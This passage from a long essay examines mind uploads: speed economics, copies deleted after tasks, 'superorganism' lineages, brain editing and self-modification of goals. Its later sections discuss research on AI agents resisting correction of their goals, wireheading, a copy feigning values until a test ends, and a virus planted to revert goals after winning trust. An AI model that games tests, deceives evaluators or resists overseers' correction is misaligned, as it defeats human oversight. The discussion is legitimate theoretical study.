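| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 15 km | 73 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 seconds | 15 m | 1 hour 45 minutes |

Fast uploads would also have to wait for everything that had not sped up with them. Hanson says that at first most of their colleagues would be ordinary humans and most physical processes would run at speeds that suit humans. Since people learn most jobs by working with others, great speed might not be worth the hardware. It would be more worthwhile once whole communities of uploads had settled on a faster standard. Investments would also seem to grow more slowly. At 1,000 times human speed, interest of 5 per cent a year is only 0.005 per cent per subjective year,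 although Hanson expects interest rates to rise if fast uploads can build wealth faster.

Hanson's other worry, which he raised in 1994, is that uploads might go mad in some unknown way, or gradually lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. In *The Age of Em* he expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. Nobody has observed a mind of that age, and it is unclear how much of the decline seen in old people comes from ageing tissue, which an upload would not have. If Hanson is right, faster uploads would decline sooner, since at 1,000 times human speed two subjective centuries pass in about ten weeks.

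Her lineage could restart her from a snapshot taken at fifty, around the age when Hanson expects many workers to peak, but the restarted copy would lack whatever she had learned since. That loss would matter little in a job made up of short tasks, but a lot in the lifelong projects that are among the best reasons to run one mind very fast.

### The speed explosion

Fast minds could design faster computers, which would then run those minds faster still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces this "speed explosion" argument to a 1985 article by the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose designers need two subjective years of work to double computing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months,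 and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would prevent this, but thinks speed could still rise far beyond human levels, because human processing is probably far below those limits. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so the argument would work even for uploads who never became more intelligent or learned how their own brains worked.

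Sotala names the time needed to build the computers as one possible bottleneck. If each new generation also spent a year in factories, and that year, like the lawyer's hour of planning, never got shorter, ten doublings would take about fourteen years instead of just under four. The later ones would take a little over a year each, so progress would still be rapid but would no longer accelerate much.

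The argument also assumes that each doubling takes no more design work than the last, and that better computers can run a single mind faster. Schöfmann and colleagues did not get that speedup by adding chips. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects fast thinking to add little to economic growth. He attributes most of the faster growth he expects to factories that could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment.

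### The speed that pays best

Running a mind on more hardware raises its lineage's fitness as long as the extra output is worth more than the extra rent, and spending the same money on another copy wouldn't earn more. For example, speeding up a slow-running uploaded manager could let her keep track of several related projects that would otherwise need several managers and many meetings. At high speeds, though, she would spend much of her time waiting for replies.

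| Speed | Yearly rent | Yearly income | Left over | Income from $80,000 of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $96,000 (eight managers) |
| 2 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 (four managers) |
| 4 | $40,000 | $64,000 | $24,000 | $128,000 (two managers) |
| 8 | $80,000 | $96,000 | $16,000 | $96,000 (one manager) |

Running a manager at eight times human speed instead of four brings in another $32,000 but costs another $40,000, so the lineage does better with two managers at four times. If competition cut managers' pay by 35 per cent, a manager at four times human speed would earn $41,600 and still cover the $40,000 rent, but managers at every other speed in the table would lose money. Selection therefore favours the most profitable speed rather than the highest, and that speed would differ between trades. The same rule would apply to the size of a mind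 once somebody knew how to enlarge one.

Hanson expects most working uploads to run at about 1,000 times human speed, though he thinks a million-fold speed-up would still be cheap. On his figures, the typical upload could afford to run faster, so distance and the need to work with others are more likely to limit its speed. He also expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next one down.

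Running faster would give a lineage only a brief lead, because speed is a setting on rented hardware that a rival could match the same day. A tolerance for living at whatever speed pays best would be harder to imitate, and copies would inherit it. Alexander's review gives the example of a couple who have just started dating when one of them has to move to a job at 10,000 times human speed. The other works in a nightclub that runs at 100 times human speed and won't pay to speed her up, so they can no longer hold a normal conversation. An upload who refused such a transfer would lose work to one who accepted it.

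## Edited and replaced parts of the mind

An upload who runs at 1,000 times human speed still tires after a few hours of her own time, gets bored with repetitive work and needs sleep. Her lineage could avoid these limits by saving her at her best, running copies from that saved state and deleting each one before it tires. It could also edit her brain, or replace some of her faculties with hired ones, until perhaps nobody conscious remained.

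### One good hour, repeated

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) starts with a method that doesn't require editing the mind. A lineage saves an uploaded programmer at regular intervals and finds the moment when she worked best, say ten o'clock on a morning after a good night's sleep. For each short task, the lineage starts a new copy from that snapshot, explains the task, collects the result and deletes the copy. Every copy starts in the same rested state. If a job would outlast her good spell, one copy first learns the background and the lineage takes a new snapshot of her. Copies started from the second snapshot already know the background, and each does one part of the job.

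Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose the programmer normally works 12 hours in every 24 and averages 60 per cent of what she does in her best hour (these figures are invented). Her daily output then equals 7.2 of her best hours. If her computer ran fresh copies around the clock, it would equal 24, or 3.3 times as much. But if briefing each copy takes ten minutes of every hour, the gain falls to 2.8 times, and at 42 minutes it disappears. The method therefore suits small, self-contained tasks better than long negotiations.

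Much of the gain from removing fatigue would come from skipping sleep and evenings off. Hanson's *The Age of Em* cites research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. On those figures, a worker needs breaks for roughly a tenth of the working day, so removing fatigue during that day would raise output by only 10 to 15 per cent.

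One computer running hour-long tasks would delete 24 copies of the programmer a day, or 8,760 a year. Each copy has to work as well as the programmer ever did, knowing that she has less than an hour left, and must not try to escape. Shulman expects that people who care mainly about themselves would try to escape.

### Trying out changes on copies

Shulman expects more important gains from improving the upload herself. A lineage could start a thousand copies from one snapshot, teach each by a different method and give them all the same tests. The best performer would become the template for the next thousand, and the lineage would delete the other 999 to free their hardware. It could test edits the same way, including the drug-like ones Hanson imagined and others that mimic brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman thinks most of these edits would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but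 a few might make her more productive.

Slate Star Codex compares the experimenters to someone who knows no web programming but can usually change a page's background colour after enough trial and error. Unlike a psychiatrist, the experimenters could apply a drug's effect to one small region of the brain and ignore its effects on the body.

If each copy cost as much to run as one of the contract lawyers, $10,000 a year, an experiment with a thousand copies would still cost $10 million for one subjective year and $200 million for twenty. A lineage with a million copies earning $12,000 each could easily afford this, since an edit that raised their output by 5 per cent would bring in $600 million a year. The same edit would bring a lineage of ten copies only $6,000 a year. Large lineages would therefore do most of the experimenting, unless outsiders could sell their discoveries. A commenter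 on Hanson's blog post *Alexander on Age of Em* thought they could. If an edited upload did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, its copies could take over an industry while paying the researchers 5 per cent of their wages.

Shulman doubts that patents and copyright would protect such income well. Labour would be such a large share of costs that businesses would be more tempted to pirate a better worker than to pirate any program sold today. A group of copies with the same stable values could keep the improved version to itself and limit its own numbers without help from the courts. It would gain most from edits that worked only on its own kind of brain, because unrelated uploads could not use them.

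Finding subjects for experiments might be easy. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant expected that some uploads facing starvation would accept extensive experiments on their minds, perhaps for little more than a promise that nobody would leave them in abject pain. But such consent wouldn't make the programmer's copies work hard in their last hour.

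### Who would agree to be deleted

Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready, for whatever reason, to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He thinks some people already hold views that would be enough to motivate such sacrifice.

The philosopher Derek Parfit held one such view. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions carried forward, rather than being the same person in some further sense. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys the traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies.

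The survey is only partial evidence about deletion, as Shulman recognises. The traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the moment of departure, but when a copy of the programmer is deleted at eleven o'clock, the remaining copies share her memories only up to ten. She can accept this calmly only if she thinks she is losing an hour rather than her life, as in Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party.

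Other members might count each deletion as a death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies carried on her projects. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be deleted and replaced by a copy who would do more good.

Even selfish uploads would have a reason to make their copies loyal to one another. Suppose Anna cares only about her own future selves. She plans to make two copies, Barbara and Clare, and cares about both equally. If they turn out as selfish as Anna, they may fight over her savings, which is bad for one of the people she cares about. By Anna's own standards, it would be better if each copy cared about the other as much as about herself. Anna therefore has a reason to use the same training experiments to produce that attitude in herself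 before she is copied.

A lineage could test a snapshot for loyalty before putting copies of it to work. It could give test copies psychological examinations, tempt them to defect in staged situations, and inspect the running emulations directly. Every worker copied from that snapshot would start with the same motives, and the lineage would delete each one before experience changed those motives much. Shulman suggests that such copies could also serve as police or treaty inspectors.

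Competition would then favour superorganisms, because even a small advantage in productivity is decisive when wages are close to the cost of hardware. If a self-concerned upload earns $10,000 and pays $10,000 in rent, a lineage that gets 10 per cent more work from the same computer can offer $11,000 for it, and she can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms of one sort or another could easily make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

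Superorganisms might also be more dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for a population of self-concerned individuals. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers on new hardware and might regard the losses much as it regards ordinary deletions.

### Hanson's objections

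Hanson replied on his blog in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that uploads with the same values can coordinate better, though perhaps not by much, and he thinks it takes a lot of resources to keep values shared. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and parts of a large system that adapt to different work may come to want different things. He suspects that Shulman instead pictures values as a small file that every part could easily hold. He notes that values agree more closely within a brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation, although larger groups would also gain from agreement.

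He also expects a lineage that relies on one template to innovate less. Suppose three copies of the programmer each spend a year on a different job, one on payroll systems, one on games and one on air traffic control. What they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. If the lineage keeps only the copy with the best average performance, she may be much worse at each job than the specialist she replaced. The lineage could keep a separate snapshot for each job, but then it would have to keep the values of several minds aligned.

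In a later addition to his post, Hanson allows that training would have some natural efficient scale, at which all the workers in a range of tasks were copies of one intensely trained upload. He grants that these copies would agree on values more easily and so could coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. In Shulman's argument, a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power, would arise through agreements among several superorganisms, so one lineage would not need to take over everything.

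Hanson's most practical objection is that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Farmers have long faced starvation on roughly these terms. Selection might favour people who accepted such deals peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group. Lineages would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages' copies from robbing or enslaving them, and could extend those rights to dealings among their own copies with little extra effort.

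Whoever controls the hardware can enforce a contract about when a copy stops running by switching her off. They can't easily force her to concentrate during her last hour, and the snapshot method is used to get that concentrated work. A copy who doesn't mind deletion is therefore worth more than one who is only bound by a contract. But she only needs not to mind, and Hanson is right that this falls far short of loyalty to a superorganism.

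Neither of them estimates how large the disadvantages of loyalty would be, so Shulman has not shown that superorganisms would dominate. Both support the narrower claim that uploads who accept deletion calmly would outcompete those who don't. Readiness to be deleted raises fitness and makes experiments on every other trait easier. It requires no editing, because a lineage can copy people who already have it.

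### Editing out boredom and fatigue

Sotala also describes editing the brain state to remove the effects of boredom and fatigue. Unlike restoring a snapshot, this would let a single copy work for months without losing what she had learned.

The Slate Star Codex review expects employers to want the effects of a stimulant such as Adderall switched on permanently. The main drawbacks of stimulants are addiction and damage to health, which matter much less to a mind that has a backup and no body. In the review's example, an upload who starts thinking about philosophy while drafting contracts gets a higher dose. Workers might lose the ability to let their minds drift. The review also quotes Hanson's suggestion that uploads may suppress sexual desire, perhaps with a switch they control themselves.

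In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that the review underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks improve productivity, and the effect doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but may find a problem or an opportunity that nobody had noticed. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and understand office politics, and love and sex can help form those relationships. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out.

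His evidence comes from people with bodies, who may need breaks partly for reasons that would not apply to an upload. The review's evidence is no better, because the known effects of stimulants are mostly on attention over hours, not on judgement over a career. A lineage could run an experiment to find out, but the result would depend on what it measured. Counting the contracts drafted in an afternoon would favour the stimulant, while measuring the firm's profits over five years might favour a lawyer who had daydreamed and realised that a whole class of contracts was unenforceable. Boredom can also be useful, because it can make people abandon work that is getting nowhere.

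For short, routine tasks, removing fatigue and boredom would almost certainly raise fitness, but snapshots can already remove most of both without an edit. An edit would help most in long jobs, where Hanson's objection is also strongest. I expect selection to favour a switch that a lineage could turn on for some tasks over a permanent change.

### Hiring out the mind

Bostrom takes the replacement of mental parts much further in a scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers. Neuroscience advances until people can isolate a mental module (a part of the mind that does one kind of job) and connect it to modules from other uploads. The modules may need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between them.

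Uploads then begin to hire modules to do their mental work. One upload sees no reason to know arithmetic when she can buy time on an arithmetic module to do her accounts. She hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and manages her life and assets to achieve them. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient rivals gradually outcompete them. The result may be a rich, technically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

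Bostrom offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and he questions the first premise. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit a particular executive module, in which case standard parts might hardly work at all.

Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a message to an online discussion list, gives a reason to take that doubt seriously. He compares the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only in machine-readable form. A programmer would struggle to extract a general financial system from such programs, even with dozens to study. Rafal Smigrodzki, whom he was answering, thought brains were far more orderly. He inferred that people can already divide the brain into useful parts, because a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord.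 Hanson replied that this one result doesn't show that the brain is more modular than most software.

The interface shows that engineers can replace part of the path from an intention to a movement, but it provides little evidence about whether they could remove the faculty that forms the intention. Sotala is more optimistic about modules, and suggests that a digital mind that had mastered a skill might share it with all the others. But he also notes that a functional module need not occupy one part of the brain. If language draws on memory, hearing and social understanding, for instance, an editor may not be able to separate it cleanly from them.

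An upload could outsource some tasks without such changes to her mind. She can already use a calculator, because numbers have a standard form and she can read the answer. Arithmetic is therefore the easiest of Bostrom's examples to outsource, and we can infer little from it about the others.

His second premise is that bundles of abilities on a human scale are not the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom argues that they may have been best only under the constraints of biological brains, which cannot copy a part at will or exchange signals rapidly with other brains. He points to economists' work on why firms do some jobs themselves and buy in others. Applied to an upload, hiring pays when

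price of the service + cost of explaining and checking the work < cost of doing it herself

If an upload pays $10,000 a year in rent, an hour of her thinking costs about $1.14. If a sum takes her an hour and a calculation service charges a cent, she should use the service. But if she hired somebody to decide whether she should marry or change careers, she would have to convey nearly everything she cares about and then judge whether the advice was good. Scanning her goals directly would reduce that work, but it requires the same kind of understanding that editing them does, and that understanding is hard to get.

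The third premise is that consciousness would disappear along the way. Bostrom observes that most people do not think a company is conscious over and above its staff, or that a surgeon harms anyone by removing a part of the brain that causes epilepsy. A system of hired modules might therefore contain no conscious being at any level, though the executive module or the system as a whole might be conscious. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time does not settle the matter, because it concerns perfect functional duplicates, and a standard module that serves thousands of clients would work differently from the part it replaced. *Superintelligence 18* lists the outsourcing of thought and the loss of consciousness as separate long-run possibilities. They are best kept separate because an upload could lose her own ability to do arithmetic and remain as conscious as someone who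 uses a calculator, and a mind that hired no modules could lose consciousness through some other edit.

The Slate Star Codex reviewer is also unsure what it would mean for uploads on permanent stimulants to be conscious, since they would not be doing anything interesting with their consciousness. This worry is close to Bostrom's other scenario, in which conscious workers do nothing but toil.

Outsourcing separable tasks would raise an upload's fitness for the same reason that using a calculator does. Whether outsourcing language or decisions would also raise it depends on the first two premises, and there is little evidence for or against them. The third premise would not affect selection, because an employer pays for the work whether or not anyone is conscious of doing it.

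### What the tests would miss

A lineage that selects copies by testing their productivity may keep some that have gone insane or no longer want what the original wanted. Sotala warns that some changes could cause long-term problems, and suggests intensive tests over an extended period. Such tests cost money, as in the example of the thousand copies. They also take time, although a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience twenty years in about a week. Shulman expects competition to discourage this caution. Where a small gain in productivity lets a lineage expand enormously and falling behind can push it below subsistence, risky edits could spread even if they made insanity or a change of values more likely.

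Breeding uploads for intelligence is an especially clear example of how edits could cause value drift, an unplanned change in what a mind or lineage wants. Experimenters would make random changes to many copies, give them difficult problems, keep the best solvers and repeat. Many people still function after surgeons remove one hemisphere of the brain, so brains can tolerate some large changes, and a few of the edits might well help. But nobody would know how each connection affected a copy's intelligence or kindness. Any change that improved her scores would survive, even if it also weakened her sympathy for other people. An upload starts with human values, and drift might leave many of them intact, but it might also leave her with ambition and cruelty and no compassion.

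Small risks would add up over many rounds. If each accepted change had a 2 per cent chance of shifting the upload's values in a way that the tests missed, the chance of no such shift after *k* changes would be 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 36 per cent after 50 changes. Comparing each copy only with the previous generation would make the problem worse, because that generation might already have drifted.

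Combining parts from different minds is another source of drift. Bostrom points out that modules that behave predictably alone could have unexpected effects together, and that enhancing several capacities at once might too. If an upload had also hired somebody else's module to make her decisions, she might no longer have the faculty she would have used to notice the change.

He suggests that before changing herself, an upload could give an unedited copy of herself the power to reverse the changes within some period if it judged them to be for the worse. The copy would provide a fixed standard of comparison, but it might not be able to understand a much cleverer mind or tell whether that mind was hiding something. Experimenters could also leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds had time to work out how to prevent further drift, or stop after a modest gain and use those minds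 to look for a safer method. Each precaution would let less careful rivals get ahead, so it would work best if everyone able to run such experiments agreed to it. Without an agreement, the work would tend to fall to people who were not horrified by producing large numbers of broken minds, and who might not be the most careful about the values of the copies they kept.

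## An upload that changes its own goals

An edit that makes an upload cleverer could also change what she wants by accident, and she might consider changing it on purpose. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any system able to modify itself would protect its goals from such a change. It can judge the change only by the goals it already has, and it will usually achieve less of a goal if it stops pursuing it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

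Suppose Nora, an upload who cares about art above everything else, earns $50,000 a year. An employer offers to edit her so that she loves accounting instead, and to pay her $100,000. Afterwards she would be glad she had accepted, because she would be richer and would enjoy her work. On Omohundro's argument, that is no reason to accept now, because Nora wants there to be more art, and after the edit she would have no interest in paying for any.

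Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, an agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own goals, such as maximising the time for which its stored utility function (the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them) has the value zero. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Third, an agent might change its goals because others can see the change and will treat it differently. For example, a visible desire for revenge, even revenge that leaves the agent worse off, could deter an attacker. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman. Nora's offer resembles it, because somebody else will pay her to change.

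### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their agent gives each period a score between 0 and 1 and counts later periods for less:

value = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *γu*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>3</sub> + …

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the score for the first period, and so on, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9. In each period the agent chooses an action and can also choose its next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that calculate value differently.

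A hedonistic agent scores each future period with the utility function it will have by then. Its best move is therefore to adopt a function that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goal is to stay switched on. This resembles wireheading, in which a mind produces reward directly, without bringing about what the reward used to track.

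An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and may seriously damage itself. For example, a Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and break its own computer.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof shows that, in each period, choosing a successor that would act worse in some possible situation has a lower value, so the agent chooses another. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. But a realistic chess program would leave its utility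 function unchanged, because it would win fewer games if it valued every result equally.

| Agent | Goals it uses to score the future | Behaviour it predicts | What it does when it can modify itself | Nora's answer, if nobody promises anything to art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Either its present or its modified behaviour | Seeks changes that make it easy to satisfy | Accepts, because the accountant will be satisfied |
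| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present behaviour | Is indifferent, so may damage itself | Accepts, because she expects to spend the extra $50,000 on art |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its modified behaviour | Makes only harmless changes | Refuses, because the accountant will spend nothing on art |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless to an agent's original goal if and only if the agent values the future realistically. If that goal was badly chosen, such an agent would resist anyone who tried to correct it. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches.

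Hibbard (2014) proves a simpler result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Proposition 8.1), that an agent that always picks the best combination of action and next policy will not choose to modify itself. He assumes that the environment can reach the agent only through its observations and actions, that the agent has enough computing power to work out the value of every option, and that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. For another policy to be a strict improvement, it would have to do better than the present one after at least one possible observation. But the present policy already picks the best action and next policy after every possible history, so no other policy can do better.

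The assumption about strict improvement prevents the agent from switching between equally good options. Everitt and colleagues point out that without it, Hibbard's argument shows only that some optimal agent does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

Neither result applies directly to Nora's offer. Everitt and colleagues assume that the world responds to an agent the same way whether or not it has modified itself, whereas Nora's employer would pay an extra $50,000 a year for the modification. A realistic Nora would still judge the edit by her love of art but might find a version of it worth accepting.

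### Why human minds fit the theorems badly

An emulation contains no stored utility function. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to write their goals down explicitly, so that later versions know what to preserve. Nora would have to write down her goals before she could check that an edit preserved them, but Hibbard argues that no set of rules can adequately describe people's values. Hibbard's assumptions about the agent also fail for an upload like Nora, because whoever controls her hardware can change her without going through her senses, and she could never calculate the value of every option.

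People also have conflicting wishes. Nora may want art, security for her copies and the respect of her friends, without having decided how much of one she would give up for another. Omohundro describes somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who could waste time and energy travelling in circles forever. If Nora's preferences about her own character were circular like this, each edit would look like an improvement to her before she bought it, but she could end up back at her original goals, having paid for every edit. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploits them. But a person who settles a conflict between two wishes has to decide which should take priority, and that decision already changes her goals.

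People sometimes want to change their own desires. A smoker may crave cigarettes and also want to lose the craving. If the craving is one of her goals, Omohundro's argument implies that she will protect it, yet many smokers pay for help to get rid of it. One could reply that the craving is an obstacle to her goals rather than one of them. But if we identify people's goals only by seeing which desires they keep, we can't use the argument to predict which edits they will refuse. Nora, too, might have found her devotion to art a burden for years and be relieved to lose it.

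Goals also change through learning, often with the learner's approval, as when a student takes a music course partly to acquire a taste for opera. Hibbard shows how a fixed utility function can accommodate some of this. If an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is right, and experience shifts the probabilities, it behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed function that averages them:

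*u*′(*h*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*)

where *h* is the agent's history and *P*(*u* | *h*) is the probability it gives to function *u* after that history. Everitt and colleagues warn, however, that if learning replaces the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. By that reasoning, a twenty-year-old upload should freeze her tastes at once. Few people seem to want anything like that, which suggests that most of us value the future partly by what we expect to care about later. An upload who reasons this way would be easier to persuade than a realistic agent.

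### Small mistakes that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked how Everitt and colleagues' result changes if the agent is slightly imperfect. They considered four kinds of error: slightly suboptimal choices, slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and the wrong discount rate. If the agent optimises perfectly, the last three errors do not grow. For instance, an agent whose utility function is off by at most *ε* in each period loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), however long it runs. With *ε* = 0.01 and a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10.

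Poor choices are more dangerous. If an agent may pick options worth up to *ε* less than the best one, the most it can have lost by period *t*, measured from that period onwards, is

the smaller of *ε*/*γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup> and 1/(1 − *γ*)

The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. Suppose Nora values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, and can overlook any loss smaller than 0.1, or 1 per cent of the maximum. Today, everything she could achieve from the forty-fifth year onwards is worth about 0.097 to her. She could therefore overlook the harm in an edit that leaves her love of art intact for 44 years and then destroys it. An equally careless upload who could not modify herself would choose afresh every year, and each mistake would stay small.

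A more patient upload would be safer. If Nora valued each year at 99 per cent of the year before, and could still overlook a loss of 1 per cent of the maximum, she would overlook a total loss only if it were at least about 460 years away. These are subjective years, so for a fast upload the same period would be much shorter by the calendar.

Tětek and colleagues stress that they calculated the worst case, so a typical agent might deteriorate far more slowly or hardly at all. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody outside can correct it. Even so, Omohundro's argument is weaker than it seems when applied to a human mind, which often makes poor choices. An upload may want to keep her goals and still lose them through edits that each seemed almost harmless.

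### What Nora should ask for

Nora spends $20,000 of her $50,000 income on hardware and living costs and gives the other $30,000 to artists. She also paints in the evenings, which she values as much as another $15,000 for art. After the edit, she would still need $20,000 to live on but would have $80,000 left over, and she would stop painting. (These figures are invented.) She could ask for a binding promise that part of the new income will go to art each year.

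| Choice | Money for art | Value of her own painting | Total by her present goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Accept with no promise | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept with a promise of $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Accept with a promise of $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Accept with a promise of $60,000 that has a 70 per cent chance of holding | $42,000 on average | $0 | $42,000 |

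She should accept only if

chance that the promise holds × amount promised > $45,000

Since the edited Nora could pay at most $80,000, no promise is good enough unless its chance of holding is above 56 per cent.

That chance depends on what makes the promise binding. The employer could pay the money straight into an art fund, but the accountant could still resign or take a lower-paid job. The edit could instead give her a strong dislike of breaking this particular promise. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss this method for artificial intelligences in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. (The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.) They expect most agents to change their goals only if the change serves their old goals, they care how others will treat them, and they can show others at least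 part of the change. Reputation would be a weak substitute for such an edit, because an agent that broke its word could edit itself again to regain people's trust.

A promise could also fail through a second edit. Miller and colleagues imagine one machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Then a powerful third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine now hates paperclips, although it judged each change worthwhile when it made it. It could have protected itself by accepting later changes only if they were also improvements by its original goal, but the second machine might not have trusted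 a partner with such a rule.

Nora's answer also depends on how well she can do without the edit. If competition cut her income to $25,000, she could give artists only $5,000. Counting her painting, refusing would then be worth $20,000, so a secure promise of $25,000 would be enough. If she were about to lose her hardware, almost any secure promise would do more for art than refusing. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a similar bargain, in which criminal systems might accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration. Omohundro's argument therefore gives the least protection to the goals of the poorest uploads.

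Unlike an employee with a biological brain, an upload like Nora could also stay as she is and let the employer edit a copy of her. She would go on painting and supporting artists, so the money the copy sent to art would be a gain if it covered what Nora had spent on making the copy. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* gives a reason to keep the original running: an agent can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. But the copy would be one more upload who loves accounting, and she might later pay for copies of herself.

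### Proofs, tests and safety pacts

Sotala mentions that a mind might formally prove that an edit will not alter its current goals. To do this, Nora would state her goals exactly, build a mathematical model of her edited brain, prove that the edited brain would pursue the same goals, and allow the edit only if the proof was correct. Everitt and colleagues cite a theoretical design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Uploads would probably fail at the first step, stating their goals exactly. Requiring a proof of unchanged goals would also rule out the accounting edit, which changes Nora's goals deliberately. The method would be more useful for checking an edit to memory or speed.

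Nora could test the edit on a copy first, without writing down a utility function. Comparing the edited copy's spending on art with an unedited copy's would quickly reveal a large change. The test could miss a change that appears only after decades, which is the kind Tětek and colleagues' worst case allows. Running the edited copy fast would shorten the wait, but she would have to live in an artificial world that might not contain whatever would eventually change her. She would also remember Nora's plan, and if she expected to be deleted for spending too little on art, she could pretend to love it until the test was over.

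In what Bostrom calls a safety pact, an overseer can reverse an upload's edit to itself. The overseer could be an unedited copy of the upload or another agent it trusts. Before the edit, Nora would save a snapshot, choose the overseer and set a deadline. Afterwards the overseer would examine the edited Nora and restore the snapshot if it judged that the earlier Nora would not have approved of the result.

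By then, though, the accountant would have her own goals to protect and so, by Omohundro's argument, a reason to resist. The pact would work only if the overseer controlled the hardware or could call on someone who did. An overseer with a stake in the accountant's wages might leave a bad edit in place, and even an unedited copy serving as overseer could find her own goals drifting. If the overseer restored the snapshot, the accountant would lose everything she had learned since the edit and might regard this as her death.

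A safety pact also makes the edit less valuable to the employer, who is paying for someone who will keep loving accounting. Miller and colleagues make the same point about hidden ways of reverting to an old goal. An agent could plant a computer virus that would restore its former utility function once it had won its partners' trust. Its new self would not want to revert, so it would search for the virus, and its partners would trust it less because they knew such tricks were possible. A short deadline might suit both sides, since the employer would face the uncertainty for only a few months.

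### Guarded goals in a growing population

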